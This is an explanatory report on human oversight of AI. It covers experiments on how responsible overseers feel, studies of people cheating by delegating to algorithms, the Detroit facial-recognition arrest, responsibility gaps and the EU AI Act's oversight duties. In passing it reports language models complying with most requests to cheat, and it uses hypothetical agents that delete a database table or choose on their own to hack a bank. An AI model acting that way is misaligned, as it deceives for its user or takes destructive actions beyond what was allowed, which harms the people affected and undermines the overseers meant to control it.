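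People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They were also less inclined to think they had caused it or could have prevented it, and felt they understood it less. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, but people with two or more options felt more responsible for it than people with one, because they appeared to have a choice. An employer could therefore make overseers feel responsible by offering them choices that don't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible.

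The AI's restrictions improved people's decisions on the first nine flights only when they left a single action. The AI produced that improvement by removing every wrong answer. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. Perhaps the AI removed actions that most people would have avoided anyway, leaving the ones that were hard to tell apart.

Designers may therefore face a trade-off in which the only restriction that improves safety also makes overseers feel less responsible. However, the AI in this experiment made no mistakes until the last flight. If a real system sometimes removed the correct action, overseers with one option could not choose it.

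Feeling less responsible did not obviously make people more passive. They rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, and the group with one option did so most often (22 times, compared with 6 to 11 in the other groups). These numbers are small, and rejecting everything could not have saved the drone. People also rated their responsibility only after the final crash, so the ratings do not show how responsible they felt during the earlier decisions.

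The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, the responsibility they assigned to the AI did not change between groups. In the results section, however, Faas and colleagues report that the number of options had a significant effect on it (p < .01), with a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The responsibility people assigned to the AI's developer did not differ significantly. The discrepancy matters because people with one option might have moved some of their own responsibility onto the AI, or felt that there was less responsibility in total.

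A developer who approves or rejects an AI agent's commands also sees one proposed action at a time. But the developer has a meaningful choice, because rejecting a command that deletes a table would save the table. If the drone results carry over, the developer should feel more responsible for a deletion they approved than the overseers with one option felt for the crash.

### More responsible with an AI than with a colleague

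In some circumstances, people accept more responsibility because they work with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with customers' loans, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was always a human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. The description did not reveal which member was at fault.

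Participants divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100. In three of the studies, some or all participants imagined being a member of the team. The table shows how much responsibility these participants assigned to themselves.

| Study and mistake | Teammate was an AI | Teammate was a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Study 3, loans that customers could not afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
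| Study 4, discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

People who judged someone else's team also assigned more to the human when the teammate was an AI, by 9 to 14 points. (The 14 is probably 13, because the paper gives two values for one average and only the lower one fits the overall result.)

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people assign blame by looking for the team member who was free to act differently. An AI works within limits that other people have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. They point out that people usually avoid blame when they can, and that the AI was easy to blame.

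In Study 2, they tested this explanation with mediation analysis, the method that Rose and colleagues used to relate ownership to responsibility. Participants used similar sliders to divide autonomy between the two team members. Replacing the human teammate with an AI moved 17.6 points of autonomy to the remaining human, and each of those points went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility:

indirect effect = 17.6 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points

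The total effect on responsibility was 12.2 points, so perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of it. But the study did not vary autonomy separately. People also answered both questions on the same kind of slider, so some may have set it to a similar position each time.

In Study 1, answers varied much more when the teammate was an AI (a standard deviation of 33 points) than when it was a colleague (24 points). People seem to assume a fairly even split with a colleague, but they disagree about how much responsibility an AI can have. A company should therefore not assume that all its overseers will feel more responsible because the average person in these studies did.

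### Do the findings conflict?

The drone studies and the bank studies seem to contradict each other because they made different comparisons. Salatino and colleagues compared working with an AI to working without one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate to a human teammate, and none of their participants imagined working alone.

Someone who works alone has all the responsibility, so their share is 100 by definition. In Study 1, that share would fall to 41 if a colleague joined them and to 48 if an AI joined them instead. The person would have 7 points more with an AI than with a colleague, but 52 points less than alone, so both sets of findings can be true.

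Several experiments fit this pattern: people feel most responsible when they act alone, less responsible with a machine and least responsible with another person. In the writing experiment by Rose and colleagues, people felt less responsible for a text when they had an AI assistant. In the 2022 study of commanders, people felt more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human.

However, the slider cannot show that people would *feel* less responsible with an AI than alone, because every point given to one team member is taken from the other. A loan officer can feel fully responsible for a mistake and also think a colleague is fully responsible. To test the ordering, researchers could give people the same task alone, with an AI or with a person, and ask them to rate only their own responsibility.

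Perceived autonomy may explain the study by Faas and colleagues. The difference in comparisons does not, because everyone in the study oversaw the same kind of drone. The loan officer in the bank studies seems free to overrule the AI, while an overseer with only one working button has no such freedom. If people assign responsibility to whoever could have acted differently, they should assign more to the loan officer and less to the overseer. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse when procedures constrain the human.

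Imagining responsibility also differs from feeling it. Participants in the bank studies read about a mistake and had made no loan decisions themselves, so their answers may show what they think a responsible employee ought to say. People who have just pressed a button and watched a drone crash might answer differently, although even that crash had no real consequences.

### Cheating through a machine

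Felt responsibility matters most for oversight if it affects how people behave. The best evidence about behaviour comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) and concerns people who give a machine instructions. The paper reports 13 experiments in four main studies, most of which used a die-rolling game. People saw each of ten rolls and received one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The true rolls were worth 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

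In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple algorithm to report them. In the second, 801 people took part, and those in the groups with an algorithm could choose whether to use it. About half of them did. The proportion of honest people was almost the same in both studies:

| Who reported the rolls | What the person had to do | Honest people |
|---|---|---|
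| The person | Enter each number | About 95% |
| Algorithm following rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Algorithm trained on examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Algorithm pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Cheating is hard to deny for someone who writes a rule to report every roll of one as a six, but easier for someone who turns a dial towards profit and leaves the algorithm to work out how. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan compares delegation to a buffer that lowers people's own moral accountability.

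It is hard to say how much of the drop from 95% to 15% reflects a greater willingness to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accurate end, counted as honest, so a person who set the dial at random would count as honest 14% of the time. Some people may also have chosen a compromise without thinking of it as a lie. Still, the dial probably did increase cheating, because the main results also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

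Cheating also increased when people had to write explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. These people could not claim that they didn't know what the algorithm would do. They may have cheated more because they did not have to enter the false numbers themselves, or because writing one rule felt like telling one lie rather than several.

Participants then wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for an AI agent. About a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, which is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the figure for the dial. People did not ask a machine for significantly more cheating than they asked a human. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a human to declare 85%.

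These small differences suggest that the temptation comes mainly from delegating and being able to stay vague, whether or not the delegate is a machine. Earlier research on human delegates also suggests this. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people could choose someone to share out money for them, and tended to choose the delegates who would give away the least.

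The machines differed much more from humans in whether they followed the instructions. Human delegates fully complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied with about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. A human employee may resist a dishonest instruction, but a compliant machine leaves the decision entirely to the person giving it.

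### Handing over ten dollars through ChatGPT

People may also use an AI to feel better about a selfish decision they have already made. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% of people involved it, even though this made the experiment take much longer.

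People who involved ChatGPT gave the stranger significantly less. Generous people were more likely to involve it, so the difference can't be explained by selfish people choosing it more often. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel more uncomfortable keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it.

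Even so, the people who used ChatGPT had chosen to. Someone who is usually generous may have decided to keep most of the money this time and then looked for an excuse, in which case the decision to give less would have led them to use the AI. People may also have assigned the AI more responsibility because they had involved it. Randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT or make the transfer themselves would separate these possibilities.

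### Is a weaker sense of agency the cause?

A lost sense of agency could partly explain why people behaved worse in the die-rolling experiments and the $10 game, but neither shows that it does. In the ghost game by Didion and colleagues, people said they had caused the result when they had specified it, so people who set a vague goal may feel that they did not quite cause the cheating. But a vague goal also makes cheating easier to deny, takes less effort than reporting ten false numbers, and may look like something the experimenters permit.

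In the first study, Köbis and colleagues asked people how much control they felt they had, how responsible they felt and how guilty they felt about their bonus. They asked only after the task, and they found no clear interpretation of their measures of moral emotions. If delegation encouraged cheating by making people feel less responsible, we might expect people to have felt clearly less responsible in the conditions with the most cheating. The answers are not strong evidence against that explanation either, because people who have just cheated may have adjusted them to protect their self-image.

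In a follow-up study led by Neele Engelmann, people were less likely to use a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit", according to an interview with Nils Köbis. This suggests that the moral meaning of an instruction affects whether people use it. The "cheating" label presumably did not change how much control people had over the algorithm, but it made dishonesty harder to deny. Explaining how the system worked did not reduce unethical use. That counts somewhat against the idea that people cheat because they feel disconnected from what the machine does, since an explanation should make the connection clearer.

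Tontrup and Sprigman's control condition could help separate a loss of agency from a transfer of responsibility. They replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure. In both cases people did not carry out the final step themselves, which should weaken their sense of having made the transfer. If people gave less only with ChatGPT, the cause would have to be something other than this loss of agency, such as people seeing ChatGPT as able to share the blame.

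A stronger test would change people's sense of agency without changing how easily they could deny what they were doing. Every participant could use the same dial and see, before confirming, which numbers the algorithm would report. The dial would respond normally for half of them and after a short, irregular delay for the rest, which should weaken their feeling of controlling it. Both groups would know equally well what they were about to do, so if the group with the delay cheated more, a weaker sense of agency would be a plausible cause.

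Delegation can also improve people's behaviour. In the 2022 paper on the collective risk dilemma, a game in which group members must each give up some money to avoid a shared loss, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. This should not happen if handing over an action always makes people feel less responsible and therefore act more selfishly. The effect probably depends on what the task rewards and how far people have to commit in advance.

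Overseers also have different temptations from the people in these games. A player who turned the dial to profit earned up to 25 cents more, and a player who kept the $10 also gained money. A developer who approves a command without reading it saves only a few seconds and may lose a database. The closest equivalent to cheating would be for the developer to claim to have checked commands after approving them unread. None of these experiments measured whether people who feel less responsible make such false claims more often.

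## Can people fairly be held accountable for outcomes they did not feel they caused?

People can fairly be held accountable for an outcome they did not feel they caused, provided they could have prevented it and knew enough to see that they should. Not feeling a sense of agency does not in itself excuse them, but it may indicate that they lacked control or information. People who oversee AI sometimes lack both, and blaming them can then protect the people who built or bought the system.

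### What responsibility requires

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility include a control condition and a knowledge condition. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply these conditions to people who supervise AI and split control in two. On their account, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had the power to affect it (causal power), knew enough about their situation (epistemic access), and could choose any of the available actions and carry it out (self-control).

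The developer whose AI agent deleted a table seems to meet all three conditions, because they could have read the command and rejected it.

None of the conditions includes a feeling of agency. People can feel agency over something they don't control, like the circle that stopped by itself in Nakashima and Kumada's experiment. The developer may have had control without feeling any agency.

Taken literally, though, the knowledge condition would let a developer avoid responsibility by approving the command unread, since they would not know what it did. The usual answer is to ask whether the person could reasonably have found out, or to trace their ignorance back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but they chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, the developer chose not to read the command.

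### Does a missing feeling excuse anyone?

A driver who runs a red light while daydreaming may feel that the car was driving itself. We still blame the driver, because they could and should have paid attention. If detachment were an excuse, people could avoid blame by caring less about their work, and a conscientious overseer would deserve more blame than an indifferent one for the same mistake.

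On the other hand, people who don't feel they caused an outcome can be right. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the people who felt least responsible had no meaningful choice. But the other participants couldn't have prevented the crash either, so how responsible people feel is a reason to investigate how much control they had, but not a measure of it.

A lapse of attention can be a real excuse. Sterz and colleagues argue that if a job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering, the overseer lacks self-control in the relevant sense. The autopilot experiments by Gouraud and colleagues suggest that some oversight jobs may be like this. If almost anyone would have lost focus, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. This excuse applies only to overseers who are unable to concentrate, so it doesn't cover someone who feels detached but could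 still concentrate.

Accountability involves more than blame. A company can fairly ask a developer to explain what happened before anyone knows whether they were at fault, but it needs a much better reason to punish them.

### Gaps, control and crumple zones

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's defects and an operator responsible for misusing it, because each can predict and control that part of the machine's behavior. But a machine that learns can act on rules that nobody wrote or can foresee. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator then meets the conditions for responsibility, and the machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is.

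The argument depends on how specific people's foresight has to be. Anyone who gives an agent permission to delete tables can foresee that it might delete the wrong one, even if nobody can predict which table or when. If this general foresight is enough, that person is responsible for taking the risk. A gap in responsibility would then remain only for harms that people could not have anticipated even with reasonable tests and precautions.

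Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the kind of control that would prevent such gaps. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons and proposed two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

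Neither condition requires a person to approve the system's actions. An agent that has no permission to delete tables may be under more meaningful control than one that sends every command to a tired developer for approval. The phrase is still vague in practice. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that the principle is popular in the weapons debate but that there is no consensus on what it requires.

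Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, described a different danger, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it. A responsibility gap could make this more likely, because people who want someone to blame may choose whoever was nearest the controls.

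### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, though he had nothing to do with the theft. Facial recognition software had matched his photograph to an image from the shop's security video. According to Kashmir Hill's report in *The New York Times* that June, the document containing the match carried a warning that the match was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. After the match, police put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft picked him out.

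According to Green, representatives of the three companies that made the system then blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said on television that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

Green thinks the investigators were less responsible than the chief and the companies, who had introduced a poorly tested system, known to be inaccurate for Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

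There was no responsibility gap in this case. The software did not need to learn anything new to make its mistake, and the warning on the document shows that people knew it could be wrong.

Meaningful human control was missing, even though people made every decision after the match. The investigation failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the most important fact, that Williams was not the man in the video. The line-up should have been a safeguard, but the contractor compared a photograph with the same video the software had used. The tracing condition is easier to meet, because senior officers could have found out, before they adopted the system, how often it was wrong.

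The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. The detective had real power and could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft, so some of the blame was fair. But the detective did not choose the software, and blaming only the investigation drew attention away from the people who did.

Learning how the detective felt would change little. Even an officer who sincerely felt that "the computer identified him" could still have checked.

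### Whom do observers blame?

People deciding how to respond to someone whose actions caused harm may not apply the philosophers' conditions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which people from the UK and the US read about the hacking of a bank. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully.

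The second experiment varied the user's contribution. Some participants read that the user told an AI to make money by hacking the bank. Others read that he asked it only to make money quickly, and the AI decided to hack the bank. In a third version, he told the AI about his political plans and need for campaign funds, and the AI came up with both the goal and the method. The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking.

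| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Human asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Human mentioned needing funds, and the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the human to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

Observers blamed the human more than the AI when the human had specified the hacking, and less than the AI when the AI had chosen it. People judged their own role similarly in the ghost game by Didion and colleagues.

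Following instructions excused the AI much more than the human. An AI that hacked the bank on a person's instructions received 47 points of blame, while a person who hacked it on an AI's instructions received 87. Overseers who feel less responsible because they followed an AI's advice should therefore not expect others to agree. But hacking a bank is obviously wrong, and observers might blame someone less for following advice that looked sensible.

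The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and then left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions.

Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of the user, particularly when the user had asked only for money, but had little effect on their ratings of the AI. The drop is surprising, since leaving the AI unsupervised should have made the user look worse. However, the drop comes from comparing participants in two separate experiments. The developer also behaved badly in both versions, so we can't tell from these results how people would judge a user if the developer had been careful.

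The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system, although he had done the same thing. How an investigator describes an AI could therefore affect how harshly people judge its overseer.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI acted autonomously. But Matthias's argument was about whether anyone *deserves* to be held responsible, which a survey of observers can't settle. In Carro and Lagnado's study, the user who only talked about his campaign received an average of 49 points of blame for a crime he had neither requested nor approved. That looks more like a moral crumple zone than a solution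 to the gap. The result also fits the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI.

None of the stories included an overseer who approved the AI's plan. The developer whose table was deleted falls somewhere between the user who specified the hacking and the one who asked only for money, because the agent chose the command and the developer allowed it. A new version of the experiment could add an approval prompt and vary whether the user says they felt in control. This would show whether observers treat not feeling in control as an excuse.

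### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. A coding agent that tidies up a company's database would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can either build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

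The fourth paragraph covers the overseers themselves. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
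- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

A fifth paragraph has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the EU or a member state can waive this by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The Detroit case, although outside the EU, shows why "separately" matters, because a second person confirmed that match but used the same video.

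The Act's duties fall on organisations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally, although an employer or another law might, or refers to whether overseers feel in control.

The clause on automation bias is the closest the article comes to psychology, and it requires only awareness of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The Detroit document had also carried a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a provider can put a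 warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must review in an hour.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports concerns that the duty of human oversight may be incompatible with AI agents, which are designed to act independently. Under the Act, greater autonomy can be a reason to classify a system as high-risk, so the systems that are hardest to oversee may need the most oversight.

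These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety rules.

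The reasons given are delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment also confirms a grace period. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without additional obligations as long as the design does not change significantly.

The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, still has the Act taking full effect in 2028. The EU standards for AI are still unfinished. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure that the organisations writing them work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

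### When is oversight effective?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define it. Sterz and colleagues propose that overseers are effective if they meet the three conditions for moral responsibility and also have *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to do the job properly:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

An overseer lacks causal power if the stop button doesn't work, and lacks epistemic access if they cannot tell what the system is doing. Someone who supervises a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, but lacks fitting intentions.

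Most of the abilities in Article 14 correspond to one of these conditions. The ability to override or stop the system falls under causal power and self-control, while the ability to understand it and interpret its output falls under epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the law. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can be just as relevant.

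If they are right, a company is being inconsistent when it gives overseers too little power or information to do the job and then blames them for failing. The lack of power or information that makes their oversight ineffective also reduces their responsibility. The company would be responsible instead, provided it had the power and knowledge to fix this.

Holding overseers accountable can improve or weaken their oversight. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to write a report every time they override the system, they may let a doubtful output through to avoid justifying themselves.

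Regulators also need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, which might include whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a careful overseer and one who approves 40% of commands unread could both pass. The auditor could instead test whether overseers notice errors and intervene correctly. Such tests are expensive and need expertise in psychology, and their results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system.

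When faults are rare, a short test has to include extra ones, which would also make real oversight look better than it is, because people who expect more faults become more willing to intervene. For example, if false alarms and misses are equally bad, the formula for the best criterion implies that an overseer with a sensitivity of 2 would catch about 32% of the faults if 5% of commands were faulty, but only 10% if 1% were.

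Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no clear ground truth. There is no agreed test for whether someone is "aware" of automation bias, and definitions of fairness conflict. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written afterwards. They suggest combining the checklist with empirical tests, which would be used when the checklist result is unclear.

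### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Green goes further in his objection, suggesting that rules requiring oversight can do harm. He studied 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including the original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

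Green first argues that people usually can't do what these policies ask. For example, American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. Explanations of an algorithm's output can even make people trust the output more when it is wrong.

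Green's second argument is that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's concerns about its accuracy remain. Having a human involved also lets agencies and companies take credit when an algorithm works and blame its operator when it fails.

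Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence but warn against dismissing oversight, since people sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its mistakes. It would then be useful to ask what those staff had that the judges and police officers lacked. This reply is reasonable, but defining effective oversight does not show that many real overseers meet the definition.

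Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it requires more than human oversight. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain. In principle, an inaccurate system should fail these requirements even if someone is watching it. Whether it does will depend on the unfinished standards and on how strictly authorities enforce them.

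Green thinks oversight policies would shift blame to operators even if the oversight worked. The experiment with the developer suggests this shift is avoidable, because participants who knew what the developer had done assigned the developer a large causal role. In Detroit, the companies and the police chief gave their own accounts of what went wrong. An independent inquiry into how the department chose and tested the software might have spread the blame more fairly.

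Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain approval after a public review. This would still allow human overseers, and the evidence could come from the kind of tests that Langer and colleagues describe. But Green designed the proposal for governments, and a private company that gives an agent access to its database has no equivalent public to consult.

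### Is felt agency evidence of meaningful oversight?

Felt agency could be evidence of whether the conditions for effective oversight are met, even though it is not one of those conditions. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people feel in control when they are, compared with how often they feel in control when they aren't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's overseers have enough power and information to do their job. Of these, 90% say they feel in control, and so do 60% of the others, because illusions of control are common. The chance that an overseer is well placed is then:

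- if they say they feel in control: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%
- if they say they don't: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

An operator's feeling of control would be weak evidence of meaningful oversight, but its absence would be a fairly strong warning that oversight is lacking. That warning would be weaker if experienced overseers often felt detached from routine work they did well. Nobody seems to have measured, in a real workplace, how often people feel in control when their oversight is meaningful and when it is not.

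The answers would also become less reliable if anything important depended on them. An employer who could use them to show compliance would have a reason to encourage overseers to feel in control, while an overseer who could use them as an excuse after an accident would have a reason to deny having felt that way.

Employers could avoid some of these problems by regularly and confidentially asking overseers whether they feel in control, before anything goes wrong. If several people who supervise the same system say they don't, the employer should check whether the stop button works, whether the screen shows what they need to know, and whether they have time to read it. After an accident, investigators can check the same things, and their findings are better evidence of who should be held accountable than anyone's memory of how much control they felt.

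## What strengthens the sense of agency, and does that improve oversight?

Designers can strengthen an overseer's sense of agency, at least as researchers measure it, by announcing what a machine is about to do or showing how confident it is. But no experiment appears to have shown that overseers catch more errors because they feel more agency. The most direct improvements in checking have come from other changes, such as showing people what an action will lead to or holding them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

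### Announcing the next step

In the helping hands experiment, people felt more agency over a stranger's hands when they heard an instruction before each movement. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to automation in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. In two experiments, people supervised aircraft with the help of an automated system and received messages about what it would do next. The messages made people more willing to accept the system's actions and improved their performance. According to Pagliari and colleagues, the messages also increased people's sense of control.

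Felt control and performance improved together, which is encouraging for the agency hypothesis. But people who get a message about the next step also know where to look and what to expect, which could improve their performance even if their sense of agency stayed the same.

Approval prompts already show each command, but the command alone may not tell a tired reader why the agent would run it. Two studies of simulated self-driving cars tested whether giving reasons helps. *Sense of Agency in Human* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers' implicit sense of agency was strongest when the car explained both its immediate aim and its wider one. In *Aligning Minds and Machines*, automation lowered people's ratings of control, and explanations partly restored those ratings, especially explanations that covered both aims.

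The explanations in *Aligning Minds and Machines* were less effective when people had stated what they wanted and the car's actions led to a different outcome. This is good for oversight because people should feel less in control when a car doesn't do what they intended. An explanation that hid the difference would make them worse supervisors.

Greater acceptance can also have a downside. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found that people trusted an artificial agent more, and gave it more control, when it shared its intentions. Neither trust nor delegation seemed to depend on how well the team performed. Fluent explanations could therefore lead an overseer to stop watching an agent before it has earned that trust.

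### Showing confidence and easing the decision

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) tested two kinds of help in an obstacle-avoidance task. On some trials the system chose the direction instead of the participant, and on some it showed how confident it was in each direction. Both kinds of help were associated with a stronger sense of agency, more confidence in the decision and better performance.

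People felt more agency when the system chose, which is surprising because people in the autopilot experiment by Berberian and colleagues felt less. The 2022 paper's explanation is that the system made the decision less demanding. This fits the hidden-arrow experiments, in which people felt more control over the result when an action was easy to choose.

However, other results from the same study complicate this explanation. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, report that people felt a stronger sense of agency both on harder trials, where they said they put in more effort, and on trials where the system showed its confidence, where they said they put in less. So a stronger sense of agency doesn't reliably mean that someone is trying harder, whereas the agency hypothesis predicts that overseers who feel more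 agency will put more effort into checking.

### A worse assistant can strengthen binding

Vantrepotte and colleagues then varied how often the assistant was right. The 34 people in the analysis pressed an arrow key to avoid a cloud of dots that drifted left or right among other moving dots. On half the trials, the assistant preselected an arrow and people had to follow its choice. A sound came after each key press, and people estimated the delay between the two.

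The least reliable assistant made more errors than the participants did on their own, the middle one made about as many, and the most reliable one made fewer:

| Assistant's reliability | Average underestimate of the delay | Agreement with the assistant's choice (1 to 8) | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 159 ms | 4.9 | 45 |
| Medium | 146 ms | 5.7 | 55 |
| High | 127 ms | 6.3 | 67 |

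People showed the strongest binding with the assistant they found least useful. The effect of reliability depended on whether the assistant displayed its confidence. When it showed confidence scores, people underestimated the delay by 184 ms with the least reliable assistant and 121 ms with the most reliable one. Reliability made no significant difference when the scores were absent.

Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted an effect in this direction. They argue that people put more mental effort into a task when they can't rely on the assistant, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency. But effort can also shorten delay estimates by drawing attention away from time, and the experiment had no passive condition.

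The team left out ratings of agency because they thought that people who had just reported feeling in control might call the system more acceptable. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means that binding is the only evidence that agency changed. Another reason for caution is that when the assistant did not show its confidence, people showed stronger binding for choices it imposed (156 ms) than for their own (121 ms), the reverse of what the autopilot experiment found.

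When people chose freely, they were right on 82% of trials with the confidence scores and 79% without them. The benefit was significant only with the most reliable assistant. That assistant also produced the weakest binding, so a designer who tried to maximize binding would choose the assistant that gave the worst advice.

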